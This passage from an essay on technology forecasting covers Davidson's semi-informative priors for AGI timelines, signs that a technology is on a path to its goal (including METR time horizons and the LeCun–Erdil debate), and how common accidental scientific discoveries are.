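| Ambitious but feasible goals of serious scientific fields | About ten major successes | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A list of ten, and a guess at how many will arrive | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two historical cases | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
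| Notable mathematical conjectures | Data on how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The evidence for the top row is in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Its examples include particle physics, from before the discovery of the electron to the finished standard model (1895 to 1970); antibiotics (1900 to 1962); and flight, from before the first aeroplane to the Moon landing (1900 to 1969). The examples took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

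Davidson then lowers this probability to get a cautious estimate, because general AI may be harder than anything on the list and may need several separate breakthroughs. The list also leaves out research that failed, and he divides the probability by three for this alone. He ends at 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. He writes that this "feels roughly right".

The ten technologies in the second row serve as a check on the method. If it gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict too many world-changing inventions. Davidson expects, on average, fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in a decade, so he caps the first-trial probability at 1/100, though he puts very little weight on the exact figure.

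The historical transformations also set an upper limit, because general AI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. Two such events spread evenly over ten thousand years would mean a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Davidson instead assumes that the chance rises and falls with the pace of technological progress, which is much faster now, and gets 1 in 130. He concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to that of general AI.

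The best data are on mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts looked at notable conjectures that it had not picked for their difficulty, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that rate, half would be solved within about 118 years. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability for AI gives a 6% chance of general AI being built between 2021 and 2036. But a conjecture is a single precise question, and Davidson doubts that answering one is much like building general AI.

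### How 4% became 8%

Counting trials in calendar years leaves out how fast a field is growing, so Davidson also counts them by research effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the work required.

He assumes that the yearly figure of 1/300 suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing at about 11%, judging by its published papers, so it went through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year. The 65 years up to 2020 then count as about 161 years, and the next 16 as about 40. The chance by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 161 + 40), or 8%.

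In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This gives about 15%, mainly because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it. The computation for GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson considered a range of $100 million to $100 billion for spending on the largest system in 2036.

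A later start date raises this figure too. Davidson gives half the weight to models in which nobody could have built general AI before having enough computation to run something like a human brain for two weeks. On that assumption, failures in the 1960s are almost no evidence about the chance of success today.

His final estimate combines all three kinds of trial and includes some chance that general AI is impossible. He then gives more weight to the versions of the estimate under which the failure to build general AI by 2020 was more likely.

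| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researchers' work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

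The high estimate also puts most of its weight on start dates around 2000 or later. All these figures are conditional only on general AI not having arrived by the end of 2020. If it had not arrived by 2025 either, the central estimate falls to 4.6%.

When a forecaster allows that a goal may be impossible, starting out more hopeful can lower the forecast. If a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that general AI is impossible and otherwise treats each calendar year as a trial, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 6.3% chance of general AI by 2036, but 1/10 gives only 5.9%. The more hopeful forecaster expected success long before 2020, so the failure to achieve it by then raises their estimate that the goal is impossible from 20% to 67%. The other forecaster's estimate rises only to 29%.

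### The missing failures

Every example in the supplement is a success, so it omits unmet goals such as controlled fusion power and molecular nanotechnology. Davidson acknowledges this selection effect and divides by three to allow for it, but he chose that number by judgement because he had no count of failures.

He gives two reasons why general AI may resemble the successes more than the failures. First, most experts think it is feasible. Second, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still making a sustained effort, so hopeless goals should drop out of the count early. The second reason seems weaker for AI than for many other fields, because researchers could attract money and students with programs that played chess or recognised speech, whether or not these brought general AI any closer.

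A more basic problem is that many of the examples were not goals anyone had set. Physicists in 1895 didn't know that atoms had nuclei, so they can't have been aiming at a theory of the forces inside nuclei. Another example runs from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to three billion people being connected to the internet, which the computer's builders were not aiming for. The solar power example runs from 1881 to 2017, when solar supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, and a different threshold would give a different duration. Davidson suspects that goals announced in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

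The report does not give the share of declared goals that fields go on to reach, which is the figure most important to its method. Davidson says in the supplement that ideally he would have gathered this data. He suggests doing so in future, and also testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century.

His formula does show how much the missing number matters. If a share *s* of comparable goals is reached within a hundred years, then X is 100/*s* − 99. With calendar years as trials, this gives:

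| Goals reached within a century | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1/100 | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| 25% | About 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 10% | About 1/900 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | About 1/1900 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A complete record could plausibly support any of these rows. If it showed that fields reach one declared goal in ten within a century, rather than one in four, the forecast would fall by more than half.

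### Is a year of research really a trial?

Research builds on earlier work, so each year of it is unlike a separate draw in a lottery. Nobody could have built general AI in 1957. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, argued that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials.

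Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it does little harm, because the same forecast can be expressed without trials, as a probability distribution over how long the work will take. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is then equivalent to giving general AI a 25% chance of being achieved in the first century of work.

He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks. Keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%, he found that the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because requiring more tasks makes early success very unlikely, which moves probability into later decades. This answers the worry about the shape of the forecast well, but it doesn't help with choosing the 25%.

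These models also assume that the forecaster does not know how many tasks remain. In a separate calculation, Davidson supposes that exactly three independent tasks were still unsolved in 2020 and gives each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, a generous estimate taken from Laplace's rule. The chance of completing all three is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. He considers full independence an aggressive assumption, since progress on one task often helps with another. Even so, knowing what remained to be done would change the forecast far more than changing the shape of the curve.

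### How much is judgement

Davidson says that others could reasonably differ from his reading of any one reference class by a factor of three or more. If each trial is a calendar year, dividing or multiplying the first-trial probability of 1/300 by three gives a probability of 1.6% or 8.9% by 2036. Epoch AI also finds that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

The start date matters less than one might expect, because a year in the ancient world brought far less technical progress than a year does now. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC, when people were arguably already trying to automate their work, adds thousands of years of failure and cuts the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the time before 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

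His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and what they called crazy-hard ancient ambitions. Their examples of the latter were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these. Someone who thought general AI belonged in this class would choose a much lower first-trial probability, and the mathematics would not show that they were wrong.

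Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution for this kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, though the forecaster knows much more about the fair one. Virtual successes capture part of this difference, because a forecaster who has many of them will barely change their estimate after a run of tails. But the 8% figure alone doesn't show how uncertain it is, which is a good reason to quote the range of 1% to 18% with it.

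In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, written before the report came out, Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. Davidson's published summary does list the four inputs and the weights, and he provides an online tool for readers who want to enter their own.

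The judgements may also be too coarse to distinguish similar goals. Davidson asks whether he would have made the same forecast for a chess program of grandmaster strength, or for an AI far more capable than any human. The formula gives different answers only if the forecaster chooses different inputs, and he admits that he might choose the same inputs for slightly different goals.

He therefore offers the 8% as a starting point for readers to adjust with the evidence he left out. Surveys of AI researchers at the time gave higher probabilities, which would raise the estimate. The gap between the systems of 2020 and general AI would lower the chance for the first few years. He adds that the method is of little use where forecasters can measure how far and how fast a field has progressed, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

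## How to tell whether a technology is on a path to its goal

Davidson's imaginary forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Most people who judge whether a breakthrough is near start by looking at how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, which helps only if the technology is on a path to the goal.

A technology is *on a path* to a goal if further improvement along present lines would reach it. A technology can improve for years without being on such a path. Engineers made vacuum tubes, the glass valves in early computers, steadily smaller, but no amount of shrinking would have produced a pocket computer, which needed transistors. Vacuum tubes were not on a path to the pocket computer, although electronic computing as a whole was. Whether a technology is on a path therefore depends on what the forecaster counts as "present lines".

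### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) raised this problem for AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

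His argument has three premises:

- AI research keeps following the same course, with quick success on simple tasks and then a stall.
- The successes come on tasks where a machine can follow explicit rules or check enough of the possibilities.
- The remaining tasks need abilities that people have and digital computers lack, such as noticing what matters in a situation without going through all of it.

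If all three are true, more work of the same kind will not lead to human-level intelligence.

Dreyfus had plenty of evidence for the first premise. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a six-by-six board. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. But in 1960 the program Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and by 1965 the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that machines could play on a full-sized board, though still badly. In language translation, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

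The second premise explains why draughts programs did better than chess programs. In draughts, captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program can look up to twenty moves ahead. Chess has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so looking four turns ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking over 650 billion. A good player instead notices, for example, that a rook is undefended, and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus thought that everyday language and recognizing distorted patterns depended even more on this kind of noticing, and he listed no type of program that could handle them.

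The third premise turned out to be wrong. Digital computers now beat the best human players at chess and Go and translate between hundreds of languages. Chess computers succeeded largely by searching faster, and translation improved when neural networks learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had already accused Dreyfus of thinking that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one would.

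Dreyfus was right about the methods he had studied most closely. Nobody reached good translation by adding rules to a mechanical dictionary. However, early AI had two schools, one based on logic and the other on statistics, as he and his brother Stuart later described. Most of the failures described in the 1965 paper came from the logical school, but its conclusion covered every digital computer.

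His later argument is more modest. It concerns what he called the "first-step fallacy", a term from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of the fallacy as the claim that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". The argument relies only on the point that an early success doesn't show where the line of progress ends, and doesn't require any limit on what computers can do.

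That point is correct, but it can't show that a technology is off the path, because technologies that reach their goals also have early successes. Mitchell goes further and argues that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum. She lists carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. Within a few years chatbots could hold fluent conversations, so at least one of those tasks was closer to being solved than it seemed.

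### When there is more than one route

The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that most goals need only one route to succeed, so a critic has to rule out all of them. Critics often treat a technology instead as a single series of steps that must all work. A design that needs all five of its parts to work, each with an independent 50% chance, has about a 3% chance of success. If there are five independent designs and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 67%.

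Flight is Gwern's main example. People have flown with hot air, propellers, jets and rockets, and none of these works like a bird. A critic who correctly said that the Wright brothers' methods would never produce birdlike flight would still have been wrong to conclude that people would not fly. The Manhattan Project likewise pursued several ways of making bomb material in parallel, because only one had to succeed.

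Gwern makes exceptions for goals that physical law forbids and for goals where every route runs into the same bottleneck. One proposal for improving human genomes is to select embryos over many generations in a laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do it. Writing a genome from scratch is more flexible, because chemists can join DNA in several ways.

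The 67% estimate is too high if the five designs share an unsolved problem, since they would then tend to fail together. Gwern's examples are also mostly goals that people reached. Thomas Edison's long search for a lamp filament is famous because he found one. A fair count would also include abandoned searches.

Gwern's reply and Dreyfus's first-step argument are compatible. Dreyfus points out that scientists eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and begun to work on the atomic nucleus. The goal was reachable even though alchemy was not on a path to it. A forecaster should therefore count every route when estimating whether anyone will reach a goal, but needs some reason to think a particular technology will get there before extrapolating from its progress to estimate when.

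### Toys and terrible first versions

Many important inventions began as impractical toys, but so did many inventions that never became useful. The technology analyst Benedict Evans concludes in *Not even wrong* (2020) that neither "it doesn't work" nor "people always say that" has any predictive value. He asks instead for a theory of why the technology will or won't get better.

Evans mainly compares the Wright Flyer of 1903 with the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket worn on the back. The Flyer could travel only about 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped engineers from improving it, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The belt could fly for 21 seconds and used almost a litre of fuel per second. Evans estimates that half an hour in the air would take almost two tonnes of fuel.

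Two tonnes is an underestimate, because the belt would also have to lift the extra fuel. If the belt burns a fifth of its loaded weight in 21 seconds of hovering, each further 21 seconds multiplies the required starting weight by 1.25. An engineer in 1962 could have calculated that a five-minute flight would need a starting weight about 24 times the combined weight of the pilot and the empty belt.

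Evans also describes cases that are harder to judge. Hiram Maxim wrote that in the late nineteenth century he had everything needed for flight except a light enough engine. He couldn't make a steam engine do the job, and then the internal combustion engine arrived. Evans reasonably says that waiting for an unknown invention is not a plan, but a forecaster who ruled out powered flight because it needed one would soon have been wrong.

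A roadmap can also end before the technology reaches its goal, and for years this can look the same as slow progress. Evans suggested in 2020 that self-driving cars might have reached such a dead end, with the last 10% of the problem taking 90% of the effort. Waymo has since put driverless taxis on public roads in limited areas, so the work was slow but had not reached a dead end.

In a post for AI Impacts, Korzekwa describes four patterns in major inventions. He is most emphatic that the first version is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the spot from the first laser was too faint to photograph for publication. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in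 secret and with very little material.

A second pattern is fast improvement after the breakthrough. The intensity of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Korzekwa also finds that notable but less famous advances usually come before a major one, and that experts disagree about what will work until the breakthrough happens. Few of the researchers competing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work.

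Korzekwa did not test these patterns rigorously, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. His examples are also nearly all successes. If 95% of both successful and failed technologies start out terrible, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a terrible start doesn't help predict success. Fast early improvement would be more informative if failures rarely showed it, but machine translation showed it in the 1950s, when researchers quickly solved many problems that turned out to be the easy ones.

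### Four signs, and what each is worth

*Proof that the goal is physically possible* comes most easily from nature. Birds prove that heavy things can fly, and the Sun proves that fusion releases energy. With such proof, a forecaster can rule out that the goal is impossible, but may still learn little about how to reach it. The Sun holds its fuel together with its own gravity, which no power station can do.

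*A known list of remaining obstacles* is better evidence, if people have some idea how to remove each one. But the list may be incomplete. Maxim thought he lacked only an engine, but the Wrights also had to work out how to balance and steer an aircraft. Gwern suggests asking how many ways there are to provide each necessary function, and whether any step is an unavoidable bottleneck.

The most direct sign that a technology is on a path to its goal is steady improvement on a measure close to that goal. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. But a power company would compare the fusion energy with the electricity the lasers drew from the grid, which was roughly 300 megajoules. By that measure, the experiment returned about 1%.

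*Growing investment* makes success more likely because it pays for more attempts, but investment also rises with enthusiasm. In the 1980s Japan and the United States both funded large AI programmes, and Mitchell recounts that neither delivered what its backers had promised. The US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 for his aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew one they had paid for themselves.

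The table applies these signs to four technologies, at dates when their success was still uncertain. Molecular nanotechnology here means the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that would build products by placing individual molecules.

| | Physically possible? | Obstacles known? | Steady gains? | Growing investment? | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane, 1905 | Yes, from birds | Mostly | Yes, from 59 seconds in the air to 39 minutes in two years | Little | Atlantic crossing in 1919 |
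| Rocket belt, 1962 | Not for long flights | Yes, with no way round the fuel | No | Some military money | Mostly stunts |
| Controlled fusion, about 1990 | Yes, from the Sun | Partly | Yes, in heating and confining the fuel | Large but uneven | No commercial power yet |
| Molecular nanotechnology, about 2000 | Disputed; living cells are a partial example | No agreed list | None towards a general-purpose assembler | Yes, but mostly for other work | No assembler |

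The fuel calculation would have ruled out the rocket belt in advance. Drexler's nanotechnology lacked even a terrible first version. Living cells do build things molecule by molecule, but they use soft proteins in water, while Drexler imagined stiff, factory-like machinery. Government funding was also a misleading sign of progress, because most of the money for "nanotechnology" went to new materials and chemistry.

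Around 1990, fusion showed much the same signs as the aeroplane had in 1905, and it had far more funding. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Another 25 years passed before the National Ignition Facility got more fusion energy out of a target than its lasers had delivered to it. So a forecaster could not have used these signs to tell a technology that needed fourteen more years from one that needed many decades.

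One difference visible at the time was how long each attempt took. The Wrights could alter an aircraft and fly it again within weeks, whereas a large fusion reactor takes many years to design and build. The time between attempts may therefore be a useful fifth sign. But four cases chosen with their outcomes known can only suggest this, and Wilbur Wright was pessimistic about flight in 1901 even though he could test changes quickly.

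### Are language models on a path?

Large language models are AI systems trained mainly to predict text. The best-known evidence of their steady gains comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The researchers time experts on a set of tasks, fit a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

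METR (2026) published these estimates in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore can no longer show whether the trend is continuing for the strongest models.

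The longer horizons were uncertain even before that. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. When it revised its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Small differences in doubling time can change a forecast a great deal. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes five doublings, or about 15 months at the fastest of the three rates and 32 months at the slowest.

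More importantly, this may not be the measure that matters. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that most jobs are messier, that models do worse on messy tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Dreyfus's 1965 argument is partly persuasive here, since he expected machines to do best on tasks whose meaning is explicit and does not depend on context.

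METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were often less robust. If the trends really are parallel, a weakness in one kind of work is only a delay. For example, if the horizon on messy tasks is a hundred times shorter than on clean ones, it will reach the current clean-task horizon after about 6.6 doublings, or a little over three and a half years at 196 days each. But if messy tasks need something that the models lack, their horizon will level off and this calculation won't apply.

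### LeCun's objection and the best reply to it

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, does not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world so that it can predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly, and that learning to predict words does not provide one. He has also argued for years that text contains only a small part of what a child learns by watching and handling things.

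He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces its answer piece by piece. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that the model can't repair, it will complete 1,000 steps without such an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps less than 0.01% of the time.

The growth in time horizons is a good answer to the argument about errors. If the error rate were fixed, the horizon would be too, but it grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If we assume for simplicity that failures are equally likely at every point in a task, the failure rate per hour of human work also fell about ninetyfold. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems, so the models must be getting better at avoiding or correcting mistakes.

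METR's results are a weaker answer to the argument about the physical world, because its tasks involve so little of it. Erdil (2025) gives the best reply in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, where he argues that a present inability is poor evidence of a permanent one. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, and notes that it doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Anyone extrapolating from that table would have missed most of the progress that followed.

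Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that its abilities are physically possible. He says four things together should be enough to match the brain on a cognitive task: as much computing power as the brain uses, as much computation for training as it performs in about thirty years, as much data as a person takes in, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He says developers already have the first three for most tasks.

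To estimate when developers will find the algorithm, he assumes that the computation needed for the search is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He expects the total used by developers to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. That gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, which he rounds to 20% and halves to 10% for uncertainty about the model. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

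The even spread across orders of magnitude is an assumption, and it determines the answer. Erdil's argument is also about neural networks in general, so it supports the view that some route will reach human-level AI. LeCun accepts that view, since he is working on a different route. They disagree about how much of the present technology will be used in the system that gets there.

If LeCun is right, horizons on clean software tasks may keep growing, while progress levels off on messy work, physical work and jobs unlike anything in the training data. More computation should help less and less with these kinds of work. If the defenders of language models are right, horizons on such work should keep doubling, from a lower starting point, without a new kind of system. Several years of flat results on messy tasks, despite much more computation, would be strong evidence against the defenders. It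 would be strong evidence against LeCun if a language model learned an unfamiliar job over a few weeks, as a new employee does.

Both sides would need to say in advance what still counts as a language model. Developers already train these systems on tasks by trial and error as well as on text, and give them images and software tools. If someone adds a separately trained model of the physical world and the combination works, LeCun could say that the missing part was essential, and his opponents could say that language models reached the goal with one more improvement.

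## What counts as an accidental discovery, and how common they are

Even when no present technology leads toward a goal, someone might accidentally discover one that does. People who argue this usually cite famous accidents, many of them in chemistry. To judge how well such a list supports the argument, a forecaster has to know what counts as an accident and how many accidents produced nothing useful.

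Scholars call accidental discoveries *serendipity*, a word the English writer Horace Walpole made up in a letter of 28 January 1754. According to American Scientist, he took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering things they were not looking for, "by accidents and sagacity". Walpole's own example fits this meaning badly, because he was boasting that he could find whatever he wanted by dipping into a book.

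Walpole seems to have used the word "serendipity" only once, according to The Skeptic's review of *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, a history of the word by the sociologist Robert Merton and the historian Elinor Barber. Scientists took it up only in the 1940s or 1950s. *Serendipity in the Sciences* (McCay-Peet and Wells, 2017) explains that many disliked its association with luck and error. In 1847 William Whewell, a historian of science, denied that any scientific discovery was due to accident, adding that "such accidents never happen to common men". An anonymous critic answered that accidents plainly had led to discoveries, although it took unusual talent to turn a chance observation into an advance.

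Merton thought Walpole's definition was too narrow because it left out accidents that solve the problem a researcher is already working on. Such solutions count as accidental discoveries here because an unplanned event led to them.

### Four kinds of accident

For *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) searched Merton's papers and collected 118 discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous. He sorted them into four types by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and by what the discovery solved. He named the types after Walpole, Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

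| Type | Particular problem in mind? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Pfizer tested Viagra for angina and found that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Louis Daguerre left a failed photographic plate in a cupboard, where mercury fumes produced the image |
| Bushian | No | A problem people already had | Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
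| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

The type of accident matters when forecasting whether a particular goal will be reached. A Mertonian accident happens to people already pursuing the goal, so it becomes more likely as more people work toward that goal. The other types help only if an accident elsewhere happens to solve the problem and somebody notices that it does.

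Some of the examples are hardly accidents. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan was the 606th compound in a series of tests. Each compound was likely to fail, but he was looking for a drug and found one by the method he had planned.

### Five stories from chemistry

Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible, because he wanted to sort the stories rather than verify them. Merton had written reminders in his notes to check many of them, but never got to most of them. The discoverers' own accounts of some famous cases differ from the popular versions.

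Charles Goodyear had been trying for years to make heat-resistant rubber when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove and did not melt. This is a Mertonian accident, because it solved the problem he was working on. Yaqub dates it to 1837, after ten years of searching, but the usual date is 1839, about five years after Goodyear took up rubber. He was using sulphur deliberately, having bought the rights to a sulphur treatment from another rubber worker, Nathaniel Hayward. In a book from the 1850s, Goodyear described the stove but refused to call the discovery an accident and credited close observation. He had patents to defend, which gave him a motive to say this.

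The classification of William Perkin's discovery of mauve, a purple dye, depends on which of his experiments counts. In 1856, aged eighteen, he tried to make the malaria drug quinine and got a reddish-brown powder. According to a lecture he gave forty years later, the reaction interested him, so he repeated it with a simpler chemical, aniline, and the black product contained the dye. The discovery is clearly Walpolian if it is treated as the result of the attempt at quinine, but it looks more Bushian if the second experiment is the one that counts, because he was then exploring rather than trying to make quinine.

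In 1879 the chemist Constantin Fahlberg noticed that his food tasted sweet. He went back to the laboratory and tasted everything on his worktable until he found the source, saccharin, in an overboiled beaker. Yaqub counts this as Bushian because Fahlberg was doing general research on sugar, but also notes that a sugar importer had set up the research, which makes it seem more directed. Fahlberg told Scientific American in 1886 that he had been working on coal-tar compounds. On either account he wasn't looking for a sweetener. He had made saccharin before by another method, but had no reason to taste it.

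Phosphorus and Teflon don't fit any of the four types well. Around 1669 the Hamburg alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down urine, hoping to make gold, and got a substance that glowed in the dark. He was working on a definite problem, but phosphorus didn't solve it or any other important problem at the time. Phosphorus matches came more than a century later.

In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant. One of his gas cylinders released nothing, though it weighed too much to be empty, so he and his assistant cut it open and found a white solid, later named Teflon. It was too expensive to be useful until the developers of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive uranium gas. Yaqub classifies the discovery as Stephanian at first and Walpolian once the bomb project had a use for it. But he defines a Stephanian discovery as one that comes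 from research with no particular problem in mind, which doesn't fit Plunkett's search for a refrigerant.

Of these five discoverers, only Goodyear found what he was looking for. The classification depends heavily on where the story starts, though. Yaqub points out that anyone who looked only at the moment by the stove might think Goodyear had no particular aim. Five famous cases can't show how common each type is.

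### What share of discoveries were accidents?

Published figures for how common accidental discoveries are run from 8% to 50%. In 1996 J. M. Campanario studied 205 commentaries that scientists had written on their own highly cited papers. McCay-Peet and Wells report that he included both cases in which scientists reached their goal by accident and cases in which they found something unrelated to it.

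*Predictable serendipity* (Krauss, 2026) looked at more than 750 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022 and others from textbooks and lists of great scientists (*Serendipity Revisited*, 2026). *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) cites two more figures for how common accidental discoveries are, one from a survey of researchers and one from a 2012 paper by Hargrave-Thomas on cancer drugs. ScienceAlert gives the highest figure, repeating a claim from Pagan Kennedy's book *Inventology*.

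| Sample | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 205 commentaries on highly cited papers (Campanario) | 8.3% (17 cases) |
| Over 750 major discoveries (Krauss) | About one in six |
| Over 3,000 researchers surveyed in 2016 (cited by Ross and colleagues) | 17% |
| Cancer drugs (cited by Ross and colleagues) | Up to 33% |
| Patents in a 2005 survey (cited by ScienceAlert) | 50% |

These samples contain different things. A highly cited paper may describe a useful laboratory method, while a patent may protect a small improvement to a hinge. Drugs are also hard to count, because chemists often design new ones as variants of an old one. If someone finds one drug by accident and chemists then design nine variants of it, a researcher could attribute either one or all ten of the drugs to accident.

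Definitions also differ in how much chance they require. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* sorts discoveries by explicit criteria and concludes that purely accidental ones are relatively rare in pharmacology. Most are mixed, typically beginning with a chance observation, often in laboratory animals, after which researchers deliberately test the drug in patients. An author who treats both steps as one discovery will call it an accident, while an author who separates them may credit the planned trials.

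Researchers have interpreted even Campanario's 8.3% in different ways. Ross and colleagues write that these scientists attributed their discoveries to serendipity. McCay-Peet and Wells make the much weaker claim that the commentaries reported chance or luck somewhere in the research.

These figures depend on what people choose to report. Scientific papers tend to leave out dead ends and surprises, and only 5 of the 17 original papers in Campanario's study explained or hinted at how the accident had happened. Scientists may also leave out an accident for fear of looking less competent. But a lucky break makes a good story, which may encourage people to overstate the role of luck, and Yaqub notes that funders and researchers may have foreseen some "surprises" that their proposals never mentioned. The true share of accidental discoveries could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

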